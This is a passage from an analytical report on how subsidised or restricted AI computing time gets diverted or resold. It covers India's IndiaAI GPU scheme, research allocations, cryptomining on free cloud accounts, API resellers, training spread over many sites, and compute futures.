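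The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said he saw no misuse, but he based this partly on "what Sarvam has told us" (Asianet Newsable, *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI*). He also argued that AI companies need revenue (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). Kumar's account may well be correct, but cheap chips for training still leave a company with more money to spend on chips for its commercial service, and no audit of the subsidised machines would detect that.

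Users with small allocations have a real but modest incentive to resell. In August 2026 a one-year H100 rental cost about $2.80 an hour internationally, or ₹241 at the January 2025 exchange rate. A user who bought 5,000 hours at ₹102 an hour and resold them at the international price would gain about ₹700,000, or $8,000. That might tempt a student, but a funded start-up that resold its hours would risk losing access to much larger allocations.

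Large allocations are more profitable to rent out but easier to monitor. In mid-2025 Sarvam held 93% of all the chips allocated, and the government expected a model in return. According to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*, 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026 belonged to government bodies. These bodies have little reason to rent out their GPUs.

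Resale may become harder to define if the government subsidises inference. NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* reports Krishnan as saying that the government had so far supported only training and now wanted to support inference. A start-up that runs a model for paying customers is already selling them computing time in the form of answers. If the government subsidised its inference, the start-up could pass cheap compute on to a bank by taking the bank as a customer.

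### Do cloud companies hold chips back?

The cloud companies may have a stronger reason than the users to avoid the official price, because they own the chips and can rent them to someone who pays more. A company could install its chips late or keep the best ones for commercial customers. Unlike a ration dealer who sells grain the state has already bought, it would be choosing who can use its own property. It would be cheating if it claimed subsidies for hours it hadn't supplied.

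The temptation to rent out chips on the open market instead of through the scheme grew in 2026 as prices rose. In October 2025, an H100 on a one-year contract rented for about ₹146 ($1.70) an hour, slightly above the lowest Indian bid of ₹130. By August 2026 the market price was ₹241, so a company renting out 1,000 H100s through the scheme gave up as much as ₹970 million ($11 million) a year. It would have earned more on the open market even if its chips were rented only 54% of the time, compared with 89% in October 2025.

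The low price may have discouraged some suppliers at first. Bidders offered 18,693 chips in January 2025, but by March only 14,517 were on offer at the lowest-bid rates, 22% fewer. By the end of May the number had risen to 18,417, making up most of the shortfall.

Reports of slow installation are also weaker evidence than they seem. In June 2025, two of the first ten suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had installed no GPUs. They may have benefited from waiting, but they weren't late, since they said their agreements gave them until 7 August, six months after the letter of intent.

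| Date | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 offered, of which 14,461 already installed | MeitY |
| May 2025 | 34,333 approved | Press Information Bureau |
| June 2025 | over 17,300 installed | Outlook Business |
| June 2026 | more than 45,000 "onboarded" | Financial Express |

The June 2025 count was half of the approved total, but the government had approved nearly half of that total less than three weeks before. Later figures are harder to interpret because "onboarded" may mean only that a supplier has agreed to provide a chip.

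### Idle chips during a shortage

*Democratising Compute in India*, a Takshashila Institution report, found that 15,114 of the portal's roughly 40,000 chips, or 38%, were in use in February 2026. If some of the 40,000 were not yet installed, the share of installed chips in use was higher. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India". Yet that month *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) described Indian companies waiting three or four months for GPUs.

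Suppliers that reserved their chips for better-paying customers could produce this combination, but so could several innocent causes. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, suspects that approvals take too long. Many start-ups don't need the subsidy in their first year because cloud companies give them free credits. Established companies that don't qualify have to join the commercial queue.

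The chips may also be poorly suited to training. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that many of them suit inference better than training large models (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*). If the scheme supported only training, as Krishnan said, it would have had few uses for them. The consultant Abhijeet Kate complained of short contracts and a seven-day limit on leases, which can interrupt longer runs. A supplier hoping for a better customer would like such a limit, but Kate doesn't say who imposed it, and the official price list includes contracts of up to a year. Subbarao also complained about downtime, but he was referring to AIRAWAT, a government supercomputer, so his complaint isn't evidence about private suppliers.

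The innocent causes seem more likely for early 2026, when suppliers had less to gain from withholding chips. Suppliers also asked the government for permission to sell their capacity worldwide at commercial rates. A company already renting out its chips elsewhere would have had less need to ask, unless it wanted to make the practice official. Settling the question would require comparing how long approved users and commercial customers waited for the same chip from the same supplier.

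The government agreed to the request, so such sales no longer count as diversion. (The new American rule still applies to data centres in India, so a supplier would need a licence before its H100s could serve Chinese customers above the threshold.)

The government also changed the terms for the next 10,000 chips. It will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. That comes to 438 million GPU-hours. At the average rate of ₹115 an hour, this would cost about ₹50 billion, more than the Mission's whole compute budget, though cheaper chips could halve the cost.

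Guaranteed payment gives suppliers a good reason to install chips on time. But if users are slow to apply, a supplier will have idle chips that the state has already paid for, and it could quietly rent them to someone else. That would put it in the same position as the ration dealer, and the government would need to know how each chip was being used every hour, even when no approved user had asked for it.

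## Research allocations, free cloud credits and shared accounts

IndiaAI's ordinary users pay about 60% of the rent on a chip, but many research programmes charge nothing, and cloud companies give new customers some computing time free. A user who resells free time keeps the whole sale price as profit.

### How one research programme awards time

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds ACCESS, a programme that shares out time on research computers across the country. Academics, teachers and some companies can apply. The smallest awards require only an abstract, the next size up requires a one-page proposal, and the size above that requires three to five pages. ACCESS usually decides on these within two weeks. For the largest awards, a committee of experts meets twice a year to review applications and aims to be as rigorous as the NSF is with grants.

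All but the largest awards come as credits, which the project's leader exchanges for time on a particular machine. Since March 2025, operators have been able to raise the exchange rate when demand is high and lower it when a machine is underused, according to ACCESS's *Announcements*. The rate works like a price, except that richer universities can't use money to outbid others.

Researchers cannot move credits from one project to another. They normally get half their credits at the start and half after a progress report, and they lose any unused credits when the award ends. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also forbids them to share accounts, use the machines for financial gain or run work outside the project's approved goals. ACCESS logs what users do, partly to monitor them, and publishes each project's abstract and the name of its leader.

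A project leader may add collaborators, including some from abroad, so a leader who wanted to sell computing time could add the buyer to the project without sharing a password. ACCESS therefore makes leaders responsible for vetting everyone they add and forbids them to act as a proxy for a foreign researcher. In September 2025 it announced that every user's e-mail address must match their institution (ACCESS, 2025).

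An e-mail check should stop an anonymous buyer, but not a scientist at a real company who pays a professor to list them as a collaborator. To catch that arrangement, someone would have to compare the jobs run on the machine with the project's stated goals.

Taking back unused time stops researchers from hoarding hours to sell later, but it can also encourage diversion, because hours they don't need will soon be worth nothing to them. One US Energy Department programme reclaims some unused time during the year, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. On 1 November 2026, a project that had used less than 10% of its hours was due to lose a quarter of the rest. A project that had used 50,000 of its million hours would lose 237,500. A researcher facing that loss might let a friend use the machine, or run pointless jobs to get above 10%.

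### Who goes without

Shortages of research computing are mostly shortages of GPUs. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs a national competition for computing time, awarded 84% of the ordinary computing that researchers requested for 2025–26 but only 31% of the GPU time. If it awarded all its GPU capacity, researchers requested more than three times what it had. Some probably asked for more than they needed because they expected a cut.

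In the United States the picture varies by programme. The Energy Department's INCITE programme, which awards time on three of the country's largest supercomputers, received 143 proposals for 2026, according to OLCF (2026), one of the centres that host them. Panels of experts review the proposals and each centre checks that they are technically ready to run, as INCITE (2026) explains. The applicants had asked for more than 141 million node-hours. (A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer.)

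The NSF also leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines public machines with computing donated by companies. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) counted more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. The NSF says the pilot has since supported more than 800 projects.

ACCESS had less trouble meeting demand. In the round of large awards that closed in September 2024, it gave 90 projects more than 4 million GPU-hours and said it had room to award more. The average project got 90% of what it had asked for. That average doesn't show how many applicants got nothing, and the round is too old to be good evidence of demand in 2026. But if a programme has spare computing time, somebody who misuses an hour may not deprive another researcher of it.

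Individual awards can be valuable. The Canadian alliance valued one year's computing for a project on dairy cows and poultry at about 184,000 Canadian dollars, according to Dalhousie University's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026). EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, gives small companies and start-ups up to 50,000 free GPU-hours over three months, and more for large projects, according to Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency. At the August 2026 rate of $2.80 an hour for an H100, 50,000 hours would be worth $140,000, though many of EuroHPC's chips are older or slower.

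Misuse may be harder to recognise in EuroHPC than in ACCESS. ACCESS requires users to publish their results, so it can treat secret commercial work as a warning sign, but EuroHPC wants companies to develop products. A start-up using its free hours to serve a paying client might look much like one testing its own software. The NAIRR Pilot is closer to ACCESS, since its users must work through an organisation based in the United States and make their results openly available.

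### Turning hours into coins

Selling research computing time directly is awkward because the seller has to find a buyer who trusts them, and the buyer has to run jobs on a machine whose operator keeps logs. Someone who uses the time to mine cryptocurrency doesn't need a buyer.

Someone who is forbidden to transfer their computing time can still use it to mine Bitcoin and sell the coins. Bitcoin's network awards new coins to whoever first finds a number that passes a mathematical test. The only practical way to find one is to keep guessing, so a miner with more computing power wins more often. The reward doesn't depend on whose computer did the guessing, and the coins are almost perfectly interchangeable, so the miner can sell them on an exchange at the same price as anyone else's.

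Mining cryptocurrency on a research allocation, however, earns far less than the computing is worth. In its *Semiannual Report to Congress* of March 2014, the NSF Office of Inspector General described a researcher who had used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The computing time was worth more than $150,000, and the bitcoins between $8,000 and $10,000. The public programme therefore lost at least $15 for each dollar the researcher gained.

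The researcher claimed to have been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both universities also reported that the researcher may have tried to hide the activity, including by accessing one of the supercomputers through a mirror site in Europe. The researcher lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and the NSF suspended the researcher from receiving funding from any part of the US government.

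Mining is easier to deter than resale because it recovers so little of the compute's value. Suppose getting caught would cost the researcher $500,000 in future income and grants, a figure invented for illustration. A $10,000 gain from mining would be worth that risk only if the chance of getting caught was below 2%. Selling the same hours for their full $150,000 would be worth it at any chance below 30%.

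Mining does more damage than resale for each dollar the cheat earns. A company that bought the hours from a reseller would at least have computed something it wanted, whereas the miner used up $150,000 of scientific computing to get coins worth $10,000. If the supercomputers would otherwise have stood idle, the real loss to the universities was smaller, mainly the electricity.

### Mining on free cloud accounts

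Unlike a supercomputer user with a career to protect, someone who opens free cloud accounts under false names has almost nothing to lose. In 2022 the security company Sysdig described a group it called PURPLEURCHIN, which mined cryptocurrency on services that let programmers test or run software for free. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* reproduces Sysdig's findings, which included more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy.

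Each account provided very little computing time. GitHub allowed 2,000 free minutes a month, or about 33 hours, according to Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*. So the group created accounts automatically and ran them all from a central server.

Sysdig estimated that a free account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other companies $7 to $10. If the group used every account to its limit, the providers together were losing about $21,000 to $29,000 a month. At those rates, a provider would lose more than $100,000 for the group to mine one coin of Monero, a cryptocurrency popular with criminals. Monero traded at roughly $150 in late 2022, so the providers would have lost more than $650 for each dollar mined.

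A later article from the Cloud Security Alliance gives a much lower ratio, $53 lost for each dollar of the attacker's profit, and credits it to the PURPLEURCHIN research. Sysdig had published the same ratio for a gang that mined on cloud accounts it had hijacked from businesses, so the figure may not describe free accounts.

| Where the mining took place | Provider's loss | Miner's gain | Loss per dollar gained | Miner recovers |
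|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded supercomputers | over $150,000 | $8,000 to $10,000 | at least $15 | at most 7% |
| Cloud accounts (Cloud Security Alliance) | $53 | $1 | $53 | 1.9% |
| Free cloud accounts (Sysdig, Monero) | over $100,000 | about $150 | over $650 | under 0.2% |

The last row is hard to believe as a measure of the group's earnings. At $21,000 to $29,000 a month, nearly 3,000 accounts would have needed three to five months to mine one coin. Few people would run that many accounts for that long to earn $150. Either Sysdig overestimated the cost of an account, or the group earned more from the other currencies it mined, which TechTarget mentions. The group may also have been testing its methods before trying something more profitable.

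The attackers in the later article created dozens of mining programs on each fake account, and each program probably earned only a dollar or two before the trial ran out. With two dozen programs, an account would bring in about $24 to $48. Somebody who can create accounts automatically may find that worthwhile, especially where living costs are low. (The article's writers believed their attacker was in Indonesia.)

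All three conversion rates suggest that a small charge to users would deter mining. If a miner recovers at most 7% of what the computing is worth, charging users 10% makes mining unprofitable. Miners would have little reason to exploit a subsidy like India's, which leaves users to pay 60%. The 10% charge would do little to discourage resale, because a buyer might pay several times as much. It also doesn't deter a miner with a stolen credit card, because somebody else pays the charge.

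### Who paid for the abuse

Providers first tried to make fake accounts harder to open by adding CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and by asking free users for credit card details. PURPLEURCHIN apparently got around both. These checks also inconvenience honest users, and a student without a credit card can't pass the credit card check.

Heroku went further in August 2022, two months before Sysdig published its findings, when it announced that it would end its free plans that November. It said its staff were spending an extraordinary amount of effort on fraud and abuse. It might have ended the plans anyway, since they cost money even without abuse. Once they ended, students and hobbyists had to pay or move their projects elsewhere.

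Michael Clark, a researcher at Sysdig, expected other providers to follow. He told TechTarget that users would bear the cost once companies ended their free tiers or raised their prices. The provider bears the loss at first, because it supplies the machines and electricity, but the cost then falls on the honest customers who have the fewest alternatives.

Something similar happened with grain rations in Jharkhand, where cardholders went hungry because of their dealer's earlier thefts. Jharkhand's government had a legal duty to feed them and soon reversed its policy. A cloud company, by contrast, gives away computing time to attract customers, and can stop as soon as the abuse costs more than the new customers are worth.

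### Credits for start-ups

Cloud companies give larger credits to start-ups they hope to keep as customers. Credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can exceed $100,000 for a start-up with the right investors. The start-up pays nothing for them, while an ordinary customer pays the list price for the same service, so resale at any price in between can benefit both seller and buyer.

Credits usually expire after a year or two. A start-up that receives $100,000 in credits but can use only $40,000 in time would gain by selling the other $60,000 at almost any price.

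Cloud providers' terms generally forbid customers from selling promotional credits. Amazon's, for example, say that customers may not sell, rent or otherwise transfer them. Since the credits belong to an account, a start-up that sells them has to hand over the whole account or run the buyer's work on it. The provider may notice if someone else takes over the account, but if the start-up runs the work itself, the provider sees the same customer using more computing, which is what the credits are meant to encourage.

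Evidence about this market comes almost entirely from sellers' advertisements, which offer credits or loaded accounts at large discounts. An advertisement shows the asking price, but not whether anybody paid it or whether the credits existed, and a fraudster with nothing to sell can offer the biggest discount. An average of the advertised discounts would therefore look precise but be a poor guide to actual prices.

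Even honest sellers would have to offer a discount, because the buyer takes a risk. If a company thinks there is a 40% chance that the provider will close the account before it can use any of $10,000 in credits, those credits are worth at most $6,000 to it, and less if it would also lose its data. So a large discount could mean that sellers have many unwanted credits, or that providers often close the accounts. Providers rarely announce these closures, so it is hard to tell how much they enforce their terms.

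Free credits also give people a reason to set up fake start-ups, much as cheap dollars led Venezuelans to set up fake import companies. Requiring an investor's backing for the largest amounts makes this harder, because an investor has usually met the founders.

### AI models sold below the official price

Using a finished AI model also means using compute, since each answer takes a few seconds on the laboratory's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. OpenAI began blocking API connections from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operate. Resellers get around these restrictions by passing their customers' questions through accounts in permitted places.

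The most detailed public report comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. In February 2026 it alleged that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its model, and had trained their own models on the answers. It said the developers bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Outsiders can't check these numbers against Anthropic's records. If the numbers are right, the average account handled about 670 exchanges, so a reseller would have lost little when Anthropic closed a single account.

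Resellers often charge less for model access than the laboratories do, although excluded buyers would normally expect to pay extra, as Chinese buyers do for a B300 server. Resellers can charge less because they have several ways to avoid paying the official price for access, whereas a server smuggler needs a physical server, which somebody has usually bought at the official price.

Some resellers take advantage of a gap between two official prices. Laboratories charge software developers for each token, but they also sell monthly subscriptions at a flat fee, which they can keep low because most subscribers use far less than their limit. Suppose a $200 subscription allows as much use as would cost $1,000 at the price per token. A reseller could split it among ten customers and charge each of them $30 for use worth $100. The customers would save 70%, the reseller would make $100, and the laboratory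 would have a subscriber who used every token allowed. (These prices are invented.)

Others use stolen accounts or credit cards, or collect free trial credits through false accounts. They pay almost nothing for access, and the account's owner, the card company or the laboratory bears the cost.

In Becker and colleagues' formula, the price of an illegal good has to cover what the good would cost to supply legally, plus the seller's risks. If the seller steals the good, the supply cost nearly disappears. The risks are also small when the most likely punishment is losing one account out of thousands, so competition can push the price well below the legal price.

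Finally, a reseller can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much to run, a reseller that charges 40% of the expensive model's price keeps three quarters of its revenue. The customer will struggle to notice, because a model's answers vary and a weaker model handles easy questions well. India's ration dealers did something similar when they recorded 5 kg of grain and handed over 4, but cardholders could check the amount by weighing it.

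A low resale price is therefore ambiguous. If buyers get the model they pay for, the laboratories' restrictions don't cost them any money, though the reseller can read their questions and may disappear without notice. If many buyers get a weaker model, the restrictions are keeping more people from the real one than the number of resellers suggests. Researchers could check by repeatedly putting the same hard questions to the resellers and the official service and comparing the scores, but a reseller that recognised the test could route those questions to the real model.

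## What makes computing time harder or easier to resell than other goods

Someone who buys dollars or rice on the parallel market takes the goods away, but the buyer of a GPU-hour keeps only the result, because the chip stays where it was and the hour is used up. This affects how much a reseller can sell, what a buyer will pay and how easily anyone can catch them.

### Hours that expire

GPU-hours expire like concert tickets, and a user with reserved chips is like a ticket tout who faces a new concert every hour.

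Suppose a start-up reserves eight H100s for a month, which gives it 5,840 GPU-hours, and needs only 60% of them. At the August 2026 price of $2.80 per GPU-hour, the other 2,336 hours would be worth about $6,500. But they fall at night, at weekends and in the gaps between jobs, and a buyer who can run only when the start-up is idle will pay much less. Resale is therefore less profitable than it would be if unused hours could be stored.

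Credits and allocations last longer than any particular hour, which gives their holders more time to find a buyer.

Perishability also makes diversion harder to detect, because computing time leaves no stock for inspectors to count. Officials in Jharkhand could compare the grain a dealer should have had with the grain on his shelves. But an inspector who visits a data centre in March finds the same chips whether or not the operator sold February's hours to an excluded company. The inspector could detect the sale only from the logs, which the operator usually keeps. Overall, perishability probably reduces diversion by users, who have few spare hours, but may increase diversion by operators, who have many.

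### The operator keeps the chip

A cloud company can stop a customer's job halfway through, whereas a shop can't take back rice it has sold. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud companies could therefore help enforce AI regulation by keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules.

A cloud company already counts hours for billing and can see basic technical data about how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to measure how much computing a job uses and to distinguish a large training run from inference. To check what kind of data a customer is training on, the company would need access to the customer's code and data.

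A job that a researcher runs for a bank may look just like the researcher's own, which can make resale hard to detect. A large job is harder to disguise, because the operator will notice if a user who normally uses eight chips suddenly uses 800.

The operator's control therefore reduces diversion by users, especially large-scale diversion. It doesn't stop an operator that wants to divert computing time itself, and may even help it, because the operator writes the records that an auditor would check, as India's ration dealers do.

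### Trusting a stranger with a model

A buyer of diverted computing time has to put data and programs, and often a model, on a machine that somebody else controls, whereas a buyer of a smuggled server can keep it in a locked room. A model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

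Suppose a laboratory has a model that cost $50 million to develop, and thinks there is a 1% chance that an unknown reseller will steal it. The expected loss is $500,000, as much as 179,000 hours on an H100 would cost at $2.80 each. For any smaller job, the laboratory should refuse the reseller's computing time even if it is free. (The cost and the chance are invented.)

A company that rents computing time illegally usually can't sue an operator that steals its model, as one that rents openly could. The need to trust the operator therefore reduces diversion most among the advanced developers that export controls are mainly meant to exclude. It hardly affects someone who runs a public model on public data.

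"Confidential computing", which encrypts a customer's work so that even the machine's operator can't read it, may weaken this obstacle. It would protect an illegal tenant from theft and hide its work from the authorities. But Heim and colleagues hope that with more research it could let customers prove specific facts about a job, such as which tests they ran on a model, without revealing anything else. Whether it helps resellers may depend on whether licensing authorities demand such proofs.

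### One chip, several prices

Unlike dollars, GPU-hours differ from seller to seller. Chips have different amounts of memory, and software written for Nvidia's chips may need rewriting to run on another company's. Even identical chips can come with different network connections and contracts.

In an August announcement from the futures exchange CME Group (2026), Carmen Li, chief executive of the data company Silicon Data, said that companies buying identical GPU capacity "could pay wildly different prices". She sells price indices and gave no figures, but the prices below suggest that she is at least partly right.

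| Chip and date | Lower price per hour | Higher price per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in India, January 2025 | $1.51 (lowest bid, one year) | $5.58 (published market price, on demand) | 3.7 |
| B300, 2025 | $3.04 (Tencent's reported three-year contract for 10,000 chips) | $4.55 (Liquid Compute index, late November) | 1.5 |
| B300, late November 2026 | $7.19 (Liquid Compute index) | $10.85 (implied rent, EconoTimes) | 1.5 |

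The Indian ratio is probably too high, because its upper figure is apparently a list price. Contract length and size explain part of the first two differences. The third difference is between two estimates of one chip's market price in the same week.

These differences make diversion harder, because a reseller can't simply sell at the going rate. It has to find a buyer who wants that chip, on that network, for that period, and the buyer has to check what it is getting. But the differences also make diversion easier to hide. When good-faith measures of the price differ by half, a tenant who overpays by 20% to keep its name off the contract doesn't stand out.

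### Why training needs a cluster

Ten thousand scattered GPUs are much less useful for training a large model than ten thousand in one building, whereas ten sacks of rice feed the same number of people whether they come from one dealer or ten.

In ordinary training, each chip works out how to improve the model using its own portion of the data. The chips then combine their results, update the model and start the next step. They update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Pluralis Research, a company that wants to train models over the internet, says in *Decentralized Training Looms* that internet bandwidth is roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data centre.

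At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is fast for a home or small office, takes nearly 27 minutes. If the machines had to do this after every training step, they would spend almost all their time waiting.

They can also exchange updates less often. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares the total change. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the developers of one such method, DiLoCo, could wait up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. Spread over 500 steps, a 1,600-second delay adds 3.2 seconds per step, or 8% if each step takes 40 seconds of computing.

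This calculation leaves out several factors, some of which make training over the internet easier. Machines can keep computing while they send updates, and they can compress those updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes. Each of those took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, for an average of 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 16. At that rate, the 1,600 seconds would shrink to 22.

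Other omissions make it harder. Each machine has to receive updates as well as send them, and without a central computer to combine the updates, each must download those from all the others. Home connections are also slower. Epoch AI puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sending 200 GB would take more than seven hours, or 53 seconds per step.

Memory is another obstacle. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) lists it among the main limits on training outside clusters, because in the simplest method every participant must hold the whole model. Participants also need room for the updates and other working numbers. Together with the model, these often take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes for 100 billion parameters, far more than any single chip holds. Participants can divide the model among themselves, but then they must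 pass intermediate results back and forth throughout each training step.

Finally, training is less efficient when it is split across separate groups of machines. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as one group for the same result.

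By the same extrapolation, a Chinese company that split 36,000 B200s among 109 data centres, to keep each below the new American threshold, would need about 2.5 times as much computing as it would in one cluster. Its chips would therefore do the work of roughly 14,000. The estimate extrapolates from eight groups to more than a hundred, so the true loss could be much larger or smaller. But even chips from a perfect reseller network would be worth less than half as much for large-scale training as they would be in one cluster, which reduces diversion for that purpose.

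Large companies with several big sites lose less when they split a training run between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes cloud giants that link a few clusters from volunteers who train over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a run of the first kind that would use ten gigawatts at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. This is practical for a company that already has clusters, but it does little for someone buying leftover computing time.

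### Models trained over the internet

The runs below show how far training over the internet had progressed by mid-2026. The last column is calculated using the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Computing (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each | 6 |
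| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 29 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 groups on average, most with 8 B200s | 48 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest training run of its kind. Anyone could join without approval, and software scored each participant's updates to exclude bad ones. Participants alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. The figure for INTELLECT-1 was about 82%, although its model was much smaller and its machines synchronised less often.

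The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each participant's update is about 2 GB, so with 20 participants, each would have to download about 37 GB from the other 19. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, this would take ten minutes and reduce the share of time spent computing to about two thirds. The reported time would make sense if they meant 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times faster, but then the "ordinary internet" connection would be the kind a data centre has.

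Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, and used just over half as much training text. That is impressive for a group of strangers, but far behind the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range of runs Epoch described, so the gap remained about that large, and frontier runs have probably grown since.

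Training over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates it would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to collect enough chips.

Covenant-72B also shows how little a Chinese developer would gain from buying scattered hours. Its twenty groups of eight B200s total 5.8 million TPP, less than half the new American threshold for remote access. A developer could rent twice as many chips in a single building, still under the threshold, and avoid the difficulty of training across scattered machines.

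Pluralis-8B is a more interesting case for the future because it was trained on hardware that no licensing scheme covers well. *Agora* (2026) describes how the run split the model among consumer GPUs whose owners joined and left over 40 days. If this kind of training improves, excluded developers could rely more on gaming cards and less on diverted data-centre chips.

### Small rentals for finished models

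Inference divides much more easily. A chatbot can answer two customers' questions on two continents without either machine knowing about the other.

To serve a model, a company must rent enough memory to hold it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Four B300 chips have just enough memory for that, and a standard server has eight. A company could therefore serve customers from a hundred separately rented servers, each too small to attract attention. This raises expected diversion, especially where an authority watches only for large clusters.

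Some training now also consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the good answers. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing, but different machines can work on different problems, even with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a training run described by Epoch AI, more than 800 machines produced attempts that were used to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. These machines used four times as much computing as those that did the training, so about 80% of the work was suitable for scattered rentals.

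That share comes from one run whose designers wanted to move work to scattered machines. The same company later ran the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster. Still, a developer that has one legal cluster and buys small amounts of inference elsewhere could get much more out of the cluster than you would expect from its size.

### Price indices and futures

Financial companies are trying to turn the GPU-hour into a standard product. CME Group planned to launch two futures contracts on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Under CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, a month's use of one chip, and settles in cash.

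Suppose a developer expects to rent an H100 next month and buys a contract at $2.80 an hour. If the index rises to $3.50, the developer receives $511 (730 hours × $0.70), which offsets the higher rent. No computing time changes hands, so an excluded company that bought the contract would get money but no access to a chip.

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has delayed the launch of compute futures because it isn't sure the underlying market is ready. In September it extended its review to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), which notes that companies negotiate many GPU rents in private contracts. In November the Financial Times reported a further delay of at least 60 days, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, so trading may begin in early 2027 at the earliest.

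According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the regulator asked in its August consultation whether computing can be stored, how concentrated production is, whether one producer's units can replace another's without adjustment, and how many sales take place at public prices. Resellers face much the same issues. Storage normally ties future prices to present ones. If wheat for delivery in June costs much more than wheat today, traders buy wheat now and store it. Nobody can store GPU-hours, so a temporary shortage can push their price up sharply.

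The rivals also disagree on what to measure. Intercontinental Exchange plans futures on an index from the start-up Ornn, which says it uses only prices from completed trades, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) notes that GPU capacity varies by chip, location and contract. The rent a company pays for GPUs may therefore not move with the index it uses to hedge.

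A trusted price index would make diversion slightly easier, because an approved user could look up what spare hours are worth. The authority could also use it to see how far its official price had fallen below the market. Online marketplaces for immediate rental already exist and probably matter more, since they can match a seller of spare hours with a buyer. If exchanges ever deliver actual computing time in standard units, diverted hours would become much easier to sell, though the exchange could check who was buying.

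### Results that anyone can copy

GPU-hours aren't interchangeable, but they can produce something that is, such as a model's weights. The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 GB at two bytes per parameter, and every copy works as well as the original. Once training is over, the buyer no longer needs the reseller or the chips used for training.

Catching a diverter is less useful when the diverter can copy the results of its computing elsewhere. If customs officers find a smuggled server after 90 days, they can seize it and prevent years of further use. If an operator discovers an illegal tenant after 90 days, and the tenant finished its training run in 60, there is nothing left to seize. Copying therefore raises expected diversion in schemes that exclude particular users, and makes early detection more valuable.

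Copying a trained model can also reduce the demand for diverted hours. Anyone may download Covenant-72B under an open licence, and adapting a free model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. This helps subsidy schemes, because one subsidised model can serve thousands of users who never receive an allocation. It also gives developers another way around export controls on hardware, without any resale.

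### Supercomputer licences in the 1980s and 1990s

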